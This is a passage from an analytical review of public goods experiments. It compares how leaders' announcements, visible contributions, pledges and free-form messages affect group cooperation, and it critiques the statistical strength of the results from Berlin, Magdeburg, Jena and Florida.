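The first of these estimates, taken at face value, gives a rough idea of whether lying paid. A leader who breaks her announcement saves €3.33 in that round. Followers gave 72% of the time on average, and cutting the odds by somewhat more than half would lower that to about 53%. If the other two members each became 19 points less likely to give, the pot would shrink by about €3.80 in the next round, and the leader would lose two thirds of that, or about €2.50. Any mistrust that lasted a second round would probably wipe out the gain.

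But neither finding comes from an experimental manipulation, since no one assigned leaders to break their word. Groups stayed together for the whole game, so a group with two selfish members would produce many broken announcements and few contributions even if nobody reacted to what others said or did. The regression allows for differences between individuals, and Pogrebna and colleagues say that allowing for differences between groups instead gives essentially the same results, which makes this explanation less likely for the first finding. They mention no such check for the finding about leaders' records.

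The idea that a broken announcement harms later leaders also needs a qualification, because the person who broke it stayed in the three-person group and would receive an equal share of the next pot. A player who gave less in the next round may have been unwilling to benefit someone who had broken her word, whoever was leading. To separate distrust of the person from distrust of the role, an experiment would need to replace the leader with a newcomer after she broke her word.

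The regression is flawed for announcements, as it is for deeds, because it includes the leaders' own choices. The odds of giving were nearly three times as high after an announcement of €10 as after one of €0, but leaders who announced €0 almost never gave, so how much followers alone responded to the message remains uncertain.

### What eight groups per condition can show

Pogrebna and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the difference between each kind of leader and the control. Their tests count every round as a separate observation, as shown by their standard errors, which equal the standard deviation divided by the square root of 160 for groups and of 480 for individuals. But each condition had only eight groups, and the 20 rounds of one group are closely related because earlier rounds influence players' later choices. Treating the rounds as independent makes the sample look much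 larger than it is. Eisenkopf and Kölpin, by contrast, count each group once.

Pogrebna and colleagues do not report how much the groups' 20-round averages differed, so nobody can redo the test from the published figures. The pooled experiments, with about a dozen groups per condition, had standard errors of 8 to 11 percentage points. With eight groups per condition, these would be roughly 10 to 13 points, or more if the all-or-nothing rule made groups more extreme. In Berlin, announcements raised contributions over the control by 29 points and deeds by 24 points, roughly two to three standard errors. Both gains are probably real, but much less certain than the reported p-values imply.

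The Cooperation Databank, which converts results from cooperation experiments to a common scale, records an effect of 0.61 standard deviations for this study, which matches the difference between no leader and one who makes an announcement. It bases the estimate on 48 people instead of 960 decisions, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 1.18. This still counts three people who influenced each other as three independent cases. However, the Databank's scale also uses the spread of single decisions, which makes the effect look smaller than a comparison of players' averages would.

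The evidence for ranking words above deeds is much weaker. The overall difference is 5 percentage points, about half a standard error. Pogrebna and colleagues find a significant advantage for words in rounds 7 to 14 (p < 0.005 for groups), but that 16-point gap would be only 1.2 to 1.6 standard errors by the same calculation, and they divided the rounds into three phases after looking at how contributions had developed. Their more cautious statement that announcements and deeds raised contributions "to a similar extent" fits the data, but with so small a sample, a sizeable difference in either direction could have gone undetected.

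The results about leaders' own behaviour depend less on the number of groups, because each of the 24 people in the announcement condition played both roles. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between generous and selfish people that make the other comparisons noisy. Participants gave €2.96 less per round as leaders than as followers and earned €2.98 more.

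## An experiment in which announcements did little, and why the two results differ

Astrid Dannenberg's experiment at the University of Magdeburg is the closest counterpart to the one in Berlin, but leaders' words had much less effect there. In *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments*, leaders who contributed first raised cooperation significantly, while leaders who made a nonbinding pledge had only small effects compared with groups that had no leader.

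Participants played in groups of four for ten rounds, with 25 tokens a round and a q of 0.4. In one part of the study, the experimenter decided what kind of leadership each group had. Some groups had no leader. In others, one member either contributed before the rest or made a pledge before all four chose simultaneously. Eisenkopf and Kölpin obtained the individual decisions from the groups without a leader and the groups with a first contributor, and calculated these percentages of the endowment:

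| | Groups | Everyone | Leaders | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 10 | 34.9 | – | – |
| Leader contributes first | 10 | 51.9 | 61.0 | 48.8 |

They left out the pledge groups because they studied only leaders who contribute first. In the abstract, Dannenberg describes the effect of pledges as small but gives no number.

Having one player contribute first raised the group's average contribution by 17 percentage points. About 6.5 of these points came from the leader's own larger contribution and the other 10.5 from the followers. But groups within each condition differed widely, so the standard error of the 17-point gain is about 10.5 points. Leaders gave 26 points more than players in groups without a leader, a difference of 2.4 standard errors, and followers gave 14 points more, a difference of 1.3. Dannenberg's own tests may be more sensitive than this rough calculation, since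 some tests, such as a rank test, give less weight to unusual groups. Still, these averages are stronger evidence that people give more when they have to go first than that others then follow them.

### How far apart the two results are

In Berlin, announcements raised contributions by 29 points, with a standard error of roughly 10 to 13. If the small effect in Magdeburg was between 0 and 10 points, the two estimates differ by 19 to 29 points. The standard error of that difference is about 15 to 17 points, if the pledge condition also had ten groups and they varied as much as the others. The difference is then between one and two standard errors, which chance alone could produce fairly easily.

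So the two experiments may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dannenberg's ranking of deeds above words did hold in both parts of the study, including the part in which leaders chose their own method, which counts in its favour. The designs also differ in ways that should have made words weaker in Magdeburg, so some of the difference in results is probably real.

### What leaders chose when they had a choice

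In the other part of the study, players could choose whether to lead and how. Only a few chose to contribute first, while most made a pledge or declined to lead. Eichenseer also found few people willing to lead by example, but Dannenberg's participants had a cheaper way to lead, and many chose it.

The earnings from the part with imposed leaders suggest why. If everyone gives the average for her role, these are the earnings per round:

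| | Tokens earned |
|---|---|
| Player in a group without a leader | 30.2 |
| Leader who contributes first | 30.5 |
| Follower of a leader who contributes first | 33.5 |

The leader's example raises the group's earnings by about 10.2 tokens per round. The three followers get 9.9 of these between them, and the leader gets only 0.3.

A pledge is safer for the leader than an example. If the followers ignore it and give what players without a leader give, she earns 30.2 by giving the same, practically as much as she would by setting an example. If she keeps all her tokens instead, she earns 35.5 in that round. She earns more in either case if the followers believe the pledge. Followers who find out what she did may give less afterwards, so the advantage of breaking a pledge could shrink quickly. But even a player who doesn't plan to lie can prefer words simply because she doubts that her example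 would draw much more from the others than her pledge would.

People sometimes reject an arrangement at first but come to like it after seeing it work. In *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, Dannenberg and Gallier (2019) survey experiments in which participants choose the rules of their own game, and they name a lack of opportunities to learn as one of the main barriers to good choices. In one of these experiments (Gürerk et al., 2006), players could move between an ordinary public goods game and one in which members could punish each other. The share choosing the game with punishment rose from 37% at the start to 93% after 30 rounds.

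Learning would probably do less to encourage leading by example. The players who moved to the game with punishment ended up better off, whereas a leader who contributes first learns that her followers earn three tokens more than she does. Consistent with this, Yu and Kocher's low-return volunteers became scarcer as the game went on.

### Having to lead and wanting to lead

Comparing volunteer leaders with other players can greatly overstate how much having to lead raises contributions. Suppose that two players in ten want to lead by example and would give 20 tokens in any role. The other eight give 8 tokens when they don't have to go first and 12 when they do. If only volunteers lead, leaders give 20 tokens and everyone else gives 8, a gap of 12. But making a randomly chosen player go first would raise her contribution by only 3.2 tokens on average, because the eight reluctant players would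 each give 4 more and the two willing ones would give the same as before.

Dannenberg dealt with this by sometimes overriding the first mover's choice, so a player who wanted to make a pledge might have to contribute first instead. Comparing people who wanted the same role but were given different ones shows the effect of the role (the institutional effect), while comparing people in the same role who had wanted different ones shows the effect of who volunteers (the selection effect).

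Dannenberg borrowed the method from Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010). *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* reports that groups of four in the 2010 experiment voted on which of two games to play. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The other added a fine for a player who failed to cooperate with a cooperator. About 53% voted for the fine. In the first round after the vote, 72% of players cooperated in the game with the fine and 18% in the game without it. The 54-point gap combines the effect of the fine with the effect of who had voted for it. Researchers can separate the two effects by overriding some of the votes.

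Both effects appeared in the Magdeburg experiment. Players contributed more when they had to lead by example, and those who chose to do so were particularly cooperative. The part of the study with imposed leaders is independent evidence for the first effect, because those leaders had not chosen the role and still gave 26 points more than players without a leader.

Participants didn't know how likely the experimenter was to override their choices. Dannenberg calls this less than ideal, but a compromise between asking first movers a hypothetical question about their preferred form of leadership and collecting enough observations. If a player believes her choice will rarely count, she has less reason to think hard about it and can say she wants to set an example with little risk of having to pay for it. That would inflate the stated preference for deeds, so it can't explain why so few people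 chose them.

Dannenberg and Gallier report that people tend to cooperate more under rules they choose than under rules imposed on them. But the two researchers don't conclude that letting people choose is better, because many participants fail to adopt the helpful rule and then often do badly. Leadership in Magdeburg seems to have had the same problem. Volunteers set good examples, but there were few of them, and leaders allowed to decide would usually have chosen to lead by words.

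### Did followers expect leaders to break their pledges?

An obvious reason why pledges did little is that followers expected leaders to break them. Standard theory gives followers grounds to expect this, and so does a leader's decision to make a pledge when a binding commitment was possible.

Distrust alone doesn't explain the difference from Berlin. Pogrebna and colleagues' leaders contributed only 52% of the time when they had announced they would, and their followers still gave 72% of the time. So either followers in Magdeburg were more suspicious, or the same suspicion lowered their contributions more. An experimenter could test the first possibility directly by paying followers for correctly guessing what a leader will give after her pledge, much as Gächter and Renner paid followers for guessing what the other followers would give.

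The second possible reason is that the payoffs in Magdeburg make giving riskier for a follower who doubts the leader's word. In Berlin, a player who gives everything ends up better off than if nobody had given, as long as one other member does the same (€13.33 against €10). In Magdeburg, a player who gives all 25 tokens needs two others to do so as well. With only one other giver, she earns 20 tokens, less than the 25 she would have if everyone kept their money.

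### The two designs side by side

| | Berlin | Magdeburg |
|---|---|---|
| Players per group | 3 | 4 |
| q | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| Possible contributions | €0 or €10 | Anything from 0 to 25 tokens |
| Rounds | 20 | 10 |
| Groups per condition | 8 | 10 |
| Gain from a leader who contributes first | 24 points | 17 points |
| Gain from a leader who makes an announcement | 29 points | Small |

**Group size and q.** Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model of conditional cooperators, who give if they expect few enough free riders, covers only contributions, but it extends easily to pledges. Let x be the largest share of free riders that a conditional cooperator tolerates when everyone chooses at once, and let p be the probability that the leader keeps her pledge. After a pledge, the largest share of free riders she tolerates among the other N − 2 followers is

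$$x_{\text{leader pledged}} = \frac{(N-1)\,x-(1-p)}{N-2}$$

If the leader is certain to keep her word (p = 1), this equals the limit after a visible contribution. If she might break it, the pledge reassures followers only when p is greater than 1 − x, which means they must trust her more than they would need to trust an ordinary member.

Like the earlier example of this model, the limits below assume that conditional cooperators mind each token of inequality as much as losing 0.9 tokens. The two middle rows are hypothetical games that change one feature at a time.

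| Game | Limit without a leader | Limit after a leader has contributed | How likely the leader must be to keep a pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, q = 2/3 (Berlin) | 31% | 63% | over 69% |
| 4 players, q = 2/3 | 31% | 47% | over 69% |
| 3 players, q = 0.4 | 17% | 33% | over 83% |
| 4 players, q = 0.4 (Magdeburg) | 17% | 25% | over 83% |

A lower q means that followers need more confidence in the leader before her pledge makes any difference. A larger group doesn't change how much confidence they need, but it makes a believed pledge less reassuring, because the leader is only one of several people they have to worry about. Both differences should have made pledges less effective in Magdeburg. They should also have made a leader's contribution less effective, and the gain from a leader who contributed first was somewhat smaller there.

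The percentages depend on the figure of 0.9, so they indicate direction but not size. The model also fits Berlin poorly, because leaders there kept their word less often than the 69% it requires. Either the followers overestimated how often their leaders would keep their word, or real people are easier to reassure than the people in the model.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin varied only group size in their own experiment, in which leaders contributed first and q was 0.5. A leader raised contributions by 14 points in groups of three and lowered them by 5 in groups of six. Nobody appears to have varied only group size, or only q, in an experiment where leaders made announcements.

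Followers in Berlin had to give all of their money or none of it, while those in Magdeburg could give part. If an announcement raises the share a follower wants to give from 40% to 60%, she may switch from €0 to €10 in Berlin, but in Magdeburg she would go from 10 tokens to 15. The all-or-nothing rule can therefore turn a modest change in what people want to give into a large change in what they actually give. It can also magnify a loss of trust, but it has no such effect on people whose preferred contribution stays well above or well below half.

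The rule also favoured words because it kept Berlin leaders from setting a middling example, whereas a leader in Magdeburg could give 15 tokens. Researchers could test this by running announcements with both kinds of choice in the same game, but none of the experiments described so far did that.

The number of rounds may explain part of the difference. In Berlin, leaders made a large difference only after round 6, when contributions collapsed in the groups without one. The Magdeburg game ended after ten rounds. If the Berlin game had also ended then, and rounds 7 to 10 had matched the average of rounds 7 to 14, announcements would have raised contributions by about 20 points instead of 29, and visible contributions would have raised them by about 14 instead of 24. The true figures would probably have been lower still, because contributions in the groups without a leader were presumably still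 falling in round 7.

This difference is the easiest to check, since anyone with the Berlin data could analyze only the first 10 rounds. It could account for perhaps a third of the gap between the two estimates for announcements, but it can't explain why deeds worked better than announcements in Magdeburg.

Rotating the leader's role can't explain why the two results differ. In Berlin, the leader changed from round to round. If Magdeburg's leaders kept the role, they had more to lose from a broken pledge, so pledges should have worked better in Magdeburg, but they worked better in Berlin. If Magdeburg's leaders also rotated, the two experiments don't differ on this point.

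Differences in feedback could explain why the two results differ. In Berlin, everyone saw each player's contribution under a fixed label, so followers could check a leader's announcement against what she gave. Players who see only the group's total can't check, and leaders who know this have less reason to keep their word. Pledges would therefore have been less credible in Magdeburg if its players learned less about each other. Houser and colleagues varied how easily a group could find out what its leader had done, but their leaders made suggestions to the others instead of announcing what they would do themselves.

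Pledges may have done little in Magdeburg because leaders could only state an amount. Koukoumelis and colleagues used the same endowment, group size (four) and q (0.4) as Dannenberg, and found that one-way free-form messages raised contributions substantially. In an experiment by Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006), which Pogrebna and colleagues cite, all group members could communicate before contributing. Talking face to face or in a chat room raised contributions, but exchanging numbers did not. But limited messages don't explain why pledges did so much more in Berlin, where leaders could choose only between two set announcements and followers still responded.

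### Suggestions and contributions in groups of six

Sahin and colleagues (2015) also compared words with deeds in a single experiment. Neither raised contributions much in a public goods game, but both raised them a lot in a second game, in which members mainly have to coordinate. They recruited 480 students at Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Dallas, put them in groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds, and gave each player 9 tokens a round. The member who scored highest on ten trivia questions became the leader. The others knew this, which Sahin and colleagues hoped would give the leader some legitimacy. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pool includes this experiment, although it is meant to cover only randomly chosen leaders.

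Half of the students played a public goods game. Some groups had no leader, and others had a leader who contributed first. In the remaining groups, the leader privately sent each member a suggested contribution, and then all six chose at once. This is a recommendation and not an announcement, because the leader didn't have to say what she would give herself. The figures are percentages of the endowment:

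| | Groups | Everyone | Leaders | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 8 | 68 | – | – |
| Leader contributes first | 16 | 74 | 86 | 71 |
| Leader makes suggestions | 16 | 74 | 76 | 73 |

The three group averages do not differ significantly (p > 0.40 for each comparison). Leaders who contributed first gave significantly more than their followers (p = 0.009), while leaders who made suggestions gave about as much as theirs. So leaders who made suggestions mostly did not urge others to give while keeping their own tokens, even though their suggestions did not bind them.

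Followers gave more when the leader contributed or suggested more, but the average contribution hardly changed, as in Gächter and Renner's experiment in Erfurt. One likely reason is that contributions started at about 7 of the 9 tokens and stayed high even without a leader, which left little room for improvement. Sahin and colleagues attribute the high contributions to an unusually high q of 5/6, and suggest that their instructions may have helped by drawing attention to outcomes in which everyone gives the same. But a high q isn't enough to keep contributions up, since they collapsed in Berlin's groups without a leader, so leaders there had a lot of room to make a difference.

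Eisenkopf and Kölpin list q as 0.2 for this game, but 5/6 fits the payments to participants much better. Students in groups with a leader earned 6 to 7% more than those in groups without one. Their extra contributions would have raised earnings by about 6% if q was 5/6, and by only about 1% if it was 0.2.

The correction explains why these leaders gave so much when leading seemed unprofitable. At 5/6, a leader breaks even if each follower adds just 0.04 tokens for each token she gives, so giving a lot cost her little. The correction also makes it harder to conclude that leaders achieve less in larger groups. In both six-player experiments in the pool, q was above the usual 0.4 and groups without a leader already gave more than two thirds of their tokens, so the high return may be why a leader added so little.

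The other half of the students played a weakest-link game, in which a player's earnings depend on her own contribution and the smallest contribution in the group. Nobody gains by giving less than everyone else, but giving more than the others is a waste, so the difficulty is getting everyone to expect the same high amount. Players gave 4.49 tokens on average without a leader, 7.15 when the leader contributed first, and 7.53 when she made suggestions. Both gains are statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001), but the difference between the two kinds of leader is not (p = 0.82).

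Leaders' suggestions in this game were higher than leaders' contributions, as announcements were in Berlin. In the first round, leaders suggested 8.00 tokens on average, while leaders who had to contribute first gave 6.60. Followers gave slightly more after suggestions in that round (p = 0.09), but the advantage faded over the game. Followers also had better reason to believe a high suggestion here than a high pledge in Berlin or Magdeburg, because a leader who expects the others to give 8 tokens in a weakest-link game earns most by giving 8 herself.

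## Recommendations, advice and free-form messages

An announcement tells followers only what the leader plans to give. In the Magdeburg game, someone who gives everything makes a loss unless two others do the same, and even a pledge she fully believes covers only one of them. If Ada instead recommends that everyone give 25, a follower who expects the others to listen has reason to expect 25 from each of them, although Ada hasn't said what she will give herself. In a free-form message, she can combine a pledge with a recommendation and argue for her proposal.

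Koukoumelis and colleagues tested whether talk raises cooperation mainly because people exchange promises, as many researchers thought. In their experiment, only one group member could write and nobody could reply, so the members could not exchange promises.

### One writer and three readers

For the main part of the study, Koukoumelis and colleagues recruited 216 undergraduates in Jena, Germany, and put them in groups of four for ten rounds. Some groups had no writer. In the others, one member was chosen at random to be the writer for all ten rounds. Depending on the condition, the writer could send a message before every round or only before the first. All four members received the message and knew that the others had too, and then they made their choices at the same time. Another 64 students played a single round, with or without a message.

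| | Groups | Given in the first round | Given over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds, no message | 18 | 57% | 49% |
| Ten rounds, message before every round | 18 | 90% | 89% |
| Ten rounds, one message at the start | 18 | 90% | 87% |
| Single round, no message | 8 | 28% | – |
| Single round, one message | 8 | 58% | – |

Messages raised contributions over ten rounds by 38 to 40 percentage points, compared with 29 for announcements in Berlin. The evidence is also stronger than in Berlin. Koukoumelis and colleagues count each group once in their tests and still find p < 0.01 for both comparisons with the groups without a writer. Their published standard deviations imply a standard error of at most about 11 points for each gain, so each gain is at least three and a half times its standard error.

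The effect hardly faded. In the ninth round, groups gave 85% of their endowments when the writer could write every time and 83% when she had written only once. The difference was not statistically significant in any round. Contributions in these groups fell sharply only in the tenth round. In groups without a writer, contributions declined throughout and ended at 19%.

Nine more messages added nothing, possibly because followers pay more attention to each other than to the leader once the first round is over, as Gächter and Renner found in Erfurt. A message before the first round reaches people when they have nothing else to go on. If it gets everyone to start at 25, each member then sees three others giving 25, which is a better reason to continue than another message would be.

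The writer also avoids the leader's curse. She chooses at the same time as everyone else, so she does not have to commit her tokens before the others do. If everyone gives 25 tokens, she earns 40 like the rest.

### Selfish players who go along

The Jena groups cooperated more than their members' preferences would suggest. In Zurich, Fischbacher and colleagues found that 13 of 44 students were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. If students in Jena were similar, only about a quarter of randomly formed groups of four would contain no free rider, or four or five groups out of 18. Yet in each of the two conditions with a writer, ten of the 18 groups gave everything in all of the first nine rounds. Some of these groups almost certainly had members who would have kept their money in a game played once.

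Koukoumelis and colleagues explain why such a player might go along with the message. Suppose she believes that the others are conditional cooperators and that the message has persuaded them. If she keeps her 25 tokens in the first round, she earns 55. If the others then stop giving, she earns 25 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for a total of 280. If she gives everything for nine rounds and keeps her tokens in the tenth, she earns 415 in total.

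The last round fits this account. Of the ten groups that had given everything up to then, five still did so in the tenth round when the writer had written once, and only one did when she could write in every round. The message therefore seems to have worked partly by giving selfish players something to gain from looking cooperative.

That can't be the whole explanation, because messages also raised contributions in the single-round game, where nobody could profit from a reputation. The average rose from 6.9 tokens to 14.6. Many readers now gave all or nearly all of their tokens, while many others gave few or none. The gain of about 31 points is close to the 33-point gain in the first round of the longer game.

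The single-round result comes from only eight groups per condition. The main test treats 32 people as independent, although four people who read the same message are not. Koukoumelis and colleagues report that using group averages gives the same conclusion. The stakes also differed between the two versions of the game. An endowment was worth €10 in the single round and €1.25 in each of the ten rounds, so the similar gains may be partly a coincidence.

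In all of these conditions the writer was an ordinary member with 25 tokens to keep or give, so the results don't show how well the same text would have worked coming from someone with no stake in the pot.

### What the writers wrote

Koukoumelis and colleagues had three assistants sort the messages independently by the arguments they contained and then agree on a common coding. The table shows how many first messages contained some of these arguments.

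| Argument | One message at the start (18 groups) | Message before every round (18 groups) | Single round (8 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an amount to give | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| Suggests giving everything | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| Stresses that all members must follow the suggestion | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Calculates what members would earn | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Appeals to team spirit | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Appeals to fairness | 4 | 3 | 1 |
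| Promises a specific contribution | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Most writers made no promise, though they could have. They told the others what to give, did the arithmetic and insisted that it would work only if everybody joined in. None of the writers who could write only once made a promise, yet their groups gave 87% of their endowments on average, so words can work without one. But the coders counted a promise only when a writer named her own contribution. A writer who says that all four must give 25 implies that she will give 25 too, and readers may well have taken this as a kind of pledge.

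Groups' contributions varied with the arguments in the message they received. In 13 of the groups that received a single message, the writer suggested giving everything, stressed that all must follow and calculated the payoff. Twelve of these groups gave everything through round nine, except that in two of them one member's first contribution was smaller. Of the five groups whose writers left out at least one of these arguments, one gave everything for eight rounds and the other four never did so consistently.

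This is weak evidence that the arguments caused the cooperation. Koukoumelis and colleagues did not predict the combination in advance but found it by comparing the messages of successful and unsuccessful groups, and in the condition with repeated messages two of the arguments seemed to be enough. The message writers also chose their own words, and someone who sees that full cooperation pays, and says so clearly, is probably more willing to give her own 25 tokens. To find out what the payoff calculation adds, an experimenter would have to choose at random which groups receive it.

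When writers could send a message before every round, they soon had little left to say. In the 2009 version of the paper, Koukoumelis and colleagues report that 27% of the later messages were empty or contained none of the arguments on the researchers' list. Most of the rest praised the group or told it to carry on.

A few groups started badly, and their writers tried different remedies. One writer warned the others about the consequences of low contributions, and nobody in that group free rode again until the last round. Another appealed to fairness, without lasting success. A third had caused the problem herself by giving less than she had suggested. Her group gave everything for the next three rounds, but contributions collapsed after she tried to free ride again. The others could not tell that she had given less, because contributions were listed without names.

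### Setting a target or reminding people of a rule

Koukoumelis and colleagues see the message writer mainly as someone who helps the group coordinate. Conditional cooperators will give if they expect the others to give and keep if they expect them to keep, so they have to guess what the others will do. A message that everyone knows the whole group has read gives them a reason to expect everyone to give.

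In the 2009 version they also suggested that the message may activate a norm of cooperation that people already hold. Someone who follows such a norm gives because she thinks she should, even if she doubts that others will. The single-round game can't separate these explanations, since both predict that a message raises contributions there. Gächter and Renner's method of paying followers for accurate guesses could help. If the message works only by changing expectations, readers and non-readers with the same expectations should give the same amount.

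The two explanations also predict different things about messages from outside the group. Any message that all members read could serve as a common target, whoever wrote it. But Koukoumelis and colleagues note that researchers consider listening to outsiders a poor way to raise cooperation, and they suggest that readers pay more attention to a writer who shares their fate.

### When the writer gains most

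In the Jena game, full cooperation benefits all four members equally, including the one who writes the recommendation. This is rarely true outside the laboratory, where the person urging others to contribute may have the most to gain. *Leading by Words in Privileged Groups* examined this case by having the writer benefit most from the pot.

An example shows why the writer's position is awkward. Suppose she earns 0.8 for each token in the pot and each of the three readers earns 0.4, which are the returns in Yu and Kocher's experiment. If everyone gives 25 tokens, the writer earns 80 and each reader earns 40. The readers still do better than the 25 they would have if nobody gave, but they know she has asked for something that earns her twice as much as it earns them.

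Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model of conditional cooperators would predict that the readers refuse to give. If a reader dislikes each token of inequality as much as losing 0.9 tokens, giving along with everyone else is worth 28 tokens to her, while keeping her 25 tokens is worth 38.5. With equal returns of 0.4, giving would be worth 40 to her and keeping 32.5, so she would cooperate.

In the experiment, the messages worked as well as they had with equal returns. Without messages, people seemed to give less when other members stood to gain more from the pot, roughly as one would expect of people who dislike inequality. With messages, they followed even a writer who profited most.

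Leading by deeds worked less well in Yu and Kocher's experiment, where low-return followers held back after a high-return leader contributed. These are different studies, but one possible reason is that a generous contribution from someone who gains twice as much sets a less impressive example, while her calculation that everyone would earn more than 25 is correct whoever makes it.

*Leading by Words in Privileged Groups* also found that contributions did not rise when one member wrote to the others about something other than the game, so the effect of messages about the game doesn't come simply from hearing from a fellow member.

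Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser gave group members unequal incomes in another follow-up, *A voluntary contribution experiment with one-way communication and income heterogeneity*, and again found that letting one member write to the others raised contributions. The writer steered the others towards the highest payoff they could attain.

### Whose suggestion it is

A recommendation does not need free text. Levy and colleagues gave groups non-binding suggestions for how much to contribute, which came from a leader the group had elected, a leader picked at random, or a computer.

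Suggestions from a human leader significantly influenced what group members gave, whether or not the group had elected the leader, but the same suggestions had no effect when they came from a computer. If suggestions worked only by giving everyone the same number to aim at, their source shouldn't matter, so this result is evidence against the simplest version of the coordination explanation.

Levy and colleagues conclude that information from human leaders has a unique ability to establish norms that benefit the group. But a human leader also chooses a contribution of her own, while a computer has no tokens to give. When she proposes that everyone give 15 tokens, followers may infer that she will probably give 15 herself and worry less about free riding. People may also feel worse about ignoring a person than about ignoring a machine. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by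 having a person who does not take part in the game make the suggestions. If her suggestions worked as well as a group member's, expectations about the leader's own contribution could not explain their effect.

A finding that a computer had no detectable effect is also weaker evidence than a finding that a person had one, because a small study can miss a real effect. The contrast between the two sources is convincing only if the responses to them differ significantly.

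Levy and colleagues also found that a suggestion becomes an upper bound on what followers give, so a low suggestion can reduce contributions. Suppose four players would give 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens if nobody spoke, and the leader suggests 10. If followers treat this as a limit and nobody raises her contribution, they give 5, 10, 10 and 10, and the average falls from 12.5 to 8.75. In Jena, most writers suggested the whole endowment, so their suggestions could not hold anyone back. This may be part of the reason free text looked so effective there.

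Houser and colleagues found that group members are more likely to follow suggestions when they can easily see what the leader does.

Followers can also become less willing to act on a leader's suggestions if earlier ones turn out to be bad advice. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2019) gave the leader private information about how profitable a joint investment would be and let her recommend it to the followers at no cost. The investment often benefited the leader more than the followers, so she had a reason to recommend it too often. Leaders refrained from some recommendations that could have benefited them, and followers became more likely to accept later ones. The game differs from a public goods game because each person's investment pays more when the others also invest, which gives followers less reason to free ride.

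### Leaders who talk while others work

All of these leaders asked people for money. Cooper, d'Adda and Weber (2024), in *Effective leadership across economic contexts*, tested whether words can get people to work harder. They put 692 participants at Florida State University into groups of three workers and one supervisor. The workers counted zeros in tables of ones and zeros for eight minutes per period. They could stop at any time and earn 2 cents for every second they did not work.

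In one version of the experiment, called revenue sharing, each worker received $2 times the average number of tables that the three had completed. This amounts to a public goods game with effort in place of tokens. Each table a worker completed earned 67 cents for every worker, including herself, and 67 cents for the supervisor. In the first period, a table took participants about 68 seconds on average, so a worker who completed one gave up about $1.35 in pay for not working. Dividing 67 cents by $1.35 gives a return per unit of about 0.5, which rose if workers got faster.

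All supervisors were silent in the first two periods of group work. In some groups they stayed silent, while in others they could then send free-form messages to the workers for four periods. These supervisors could write to everyone or to one worker at a time, and they sent about ten messages per period.

Under revenue sharing, the messages made hardly any difference. Cooper and colleagues compared the change in output in the 35 groups whose leader could write messages with the change in the 22 groups whose supervisor stayed silent. The messages added 0.4 tables per group and period, with a standard error of 1.8, so the data are compatible with anything from about three tables fewer to four more. For comparison, three participants working alone had completed 21 tables in the first period. In a version that paid each worker according to the lowest output in the group, the same kind of leader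 added 8.4 tables.

Under revenue sharing, leaders had plenty of room to get workers to do more. Averaged over all versions of the experiment, 52% of workers quit at some point in a period, and by the end no version had groups working close to the full time. Leaders had less room in Sahin and colleagues' public goods game, where groups without a leader already gave 68%.

The contrast with Jena may come from the leaders' position. A Jena writer could tell the others that all four of them should give everything, because she had to give as well. A leader in Florida could ask for effort but could not work on the tables herself, and she profited from every table that others completed. Her position resembles that of the privileged writer, who gains most from cooperation, except that the privileged writer could also contribute.

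The messages also differed in content. Leaders in Florida mostly praised, encouraged or joked with their workers. They rarely mentioned fairness, even under revenue sharing, which Cooper and colleagues found striking. Most writers in Jena calculated what everyone would earn. But the Florida workers also did a boring task instead of giving away tokens, and they could not see one another's output until the period ended, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

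Some leaders may nevertheless have been better than others. Three coders who had not seen the groups' results rated how leaderlike, competent and trustworthy each leader appeared from her messages. Groups with highly rated leaders produced more than their earlier output would have predicted (a correlation of 0.46 across all versions), and the relationship also held within revenue sharing. Cooper and colleagues do not call this causal. A leader can more easily sound like a good one when her workers are doing well, and the messages sometimes revealed how the group was doing.

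Cooper and colleagues cite Antonakis, d'Adda, Weber and Zehnder (2022) among the evidence that communication from a leader also raises cooperation in public goods games, which have a free-rider problem. The Florida result is therefore better read as a limit on what words can do for a leader who does no work herself than as evidence that leaders' words generally fail.

### Whether free text beats numbers

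Text appears to beat numbers if one compares the strongest results. But the experiments with each form differ widely among themselves:

| Experiment | What the leader could send | Gain over no message |
|---|---|---|
| Pogrebna and colleagues | Her own planned contribution, €0 or €10 | 29 points |
| Dannenberg | Her own planned contribution | Small |
| Sahin and colleagues | A suggested number, sent privately to each member | 6 points, not significant |
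| Koukoumelis and colleagues, ten rounds | Free text to the whole group | 38 to 40 points |
| Koukoumelis and colleagues, single round | Free text to the whole group | 31 points |
| Cooper and colleagues, revenue sharing | Free text, at any time | 0.4 tables, not significant |

The fairest comparison is between Dannenberg's pledges and the Jena messages, because the two games had the same payoffs and length. If the small effect of pledges was between 0 and 10 points, the messages did better by 28 to 40 points. The standard error of that difference is probably about 15 points, so chance alone is an unlikely but possible explanation.

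However, the two kinds of message also differ in content. Dannenberg's leaders could only state what they themselves would give, while the Jena writers mostly told everyone to give everything and showed them what they would earn. The larger effect of the Jena messages could come from the recommendation rather than the free-form text. A leader could also make a recommendation with a number, and Levy and colleagues' human leaders did influence their groups with numbers alone.

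Sahin and colleagues' experiment is a poor test of numerical recommendations, because contributions were already high and the leader sent each member a separate, private suggestion, so members couldn't be sure what the others had read. In the Jena experiment, everyone knew that the whole group had the same text, which matters if the message works by showing people what to expect of each other.

Bochet, Page and Putterman provide more direct evidence, because they found within a single study that conversation raised contributions and exchanging numbers did not. But all the members could communicate in their study, not just a leader. People in a chat room could argue, agree on a plan and promise to stick to it, while members who exchanged numbers may have ended up with four different ones. A single leader who names one number avoids that confusion, so a leader's number might raise contributions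 even though exchanging numbers did not.

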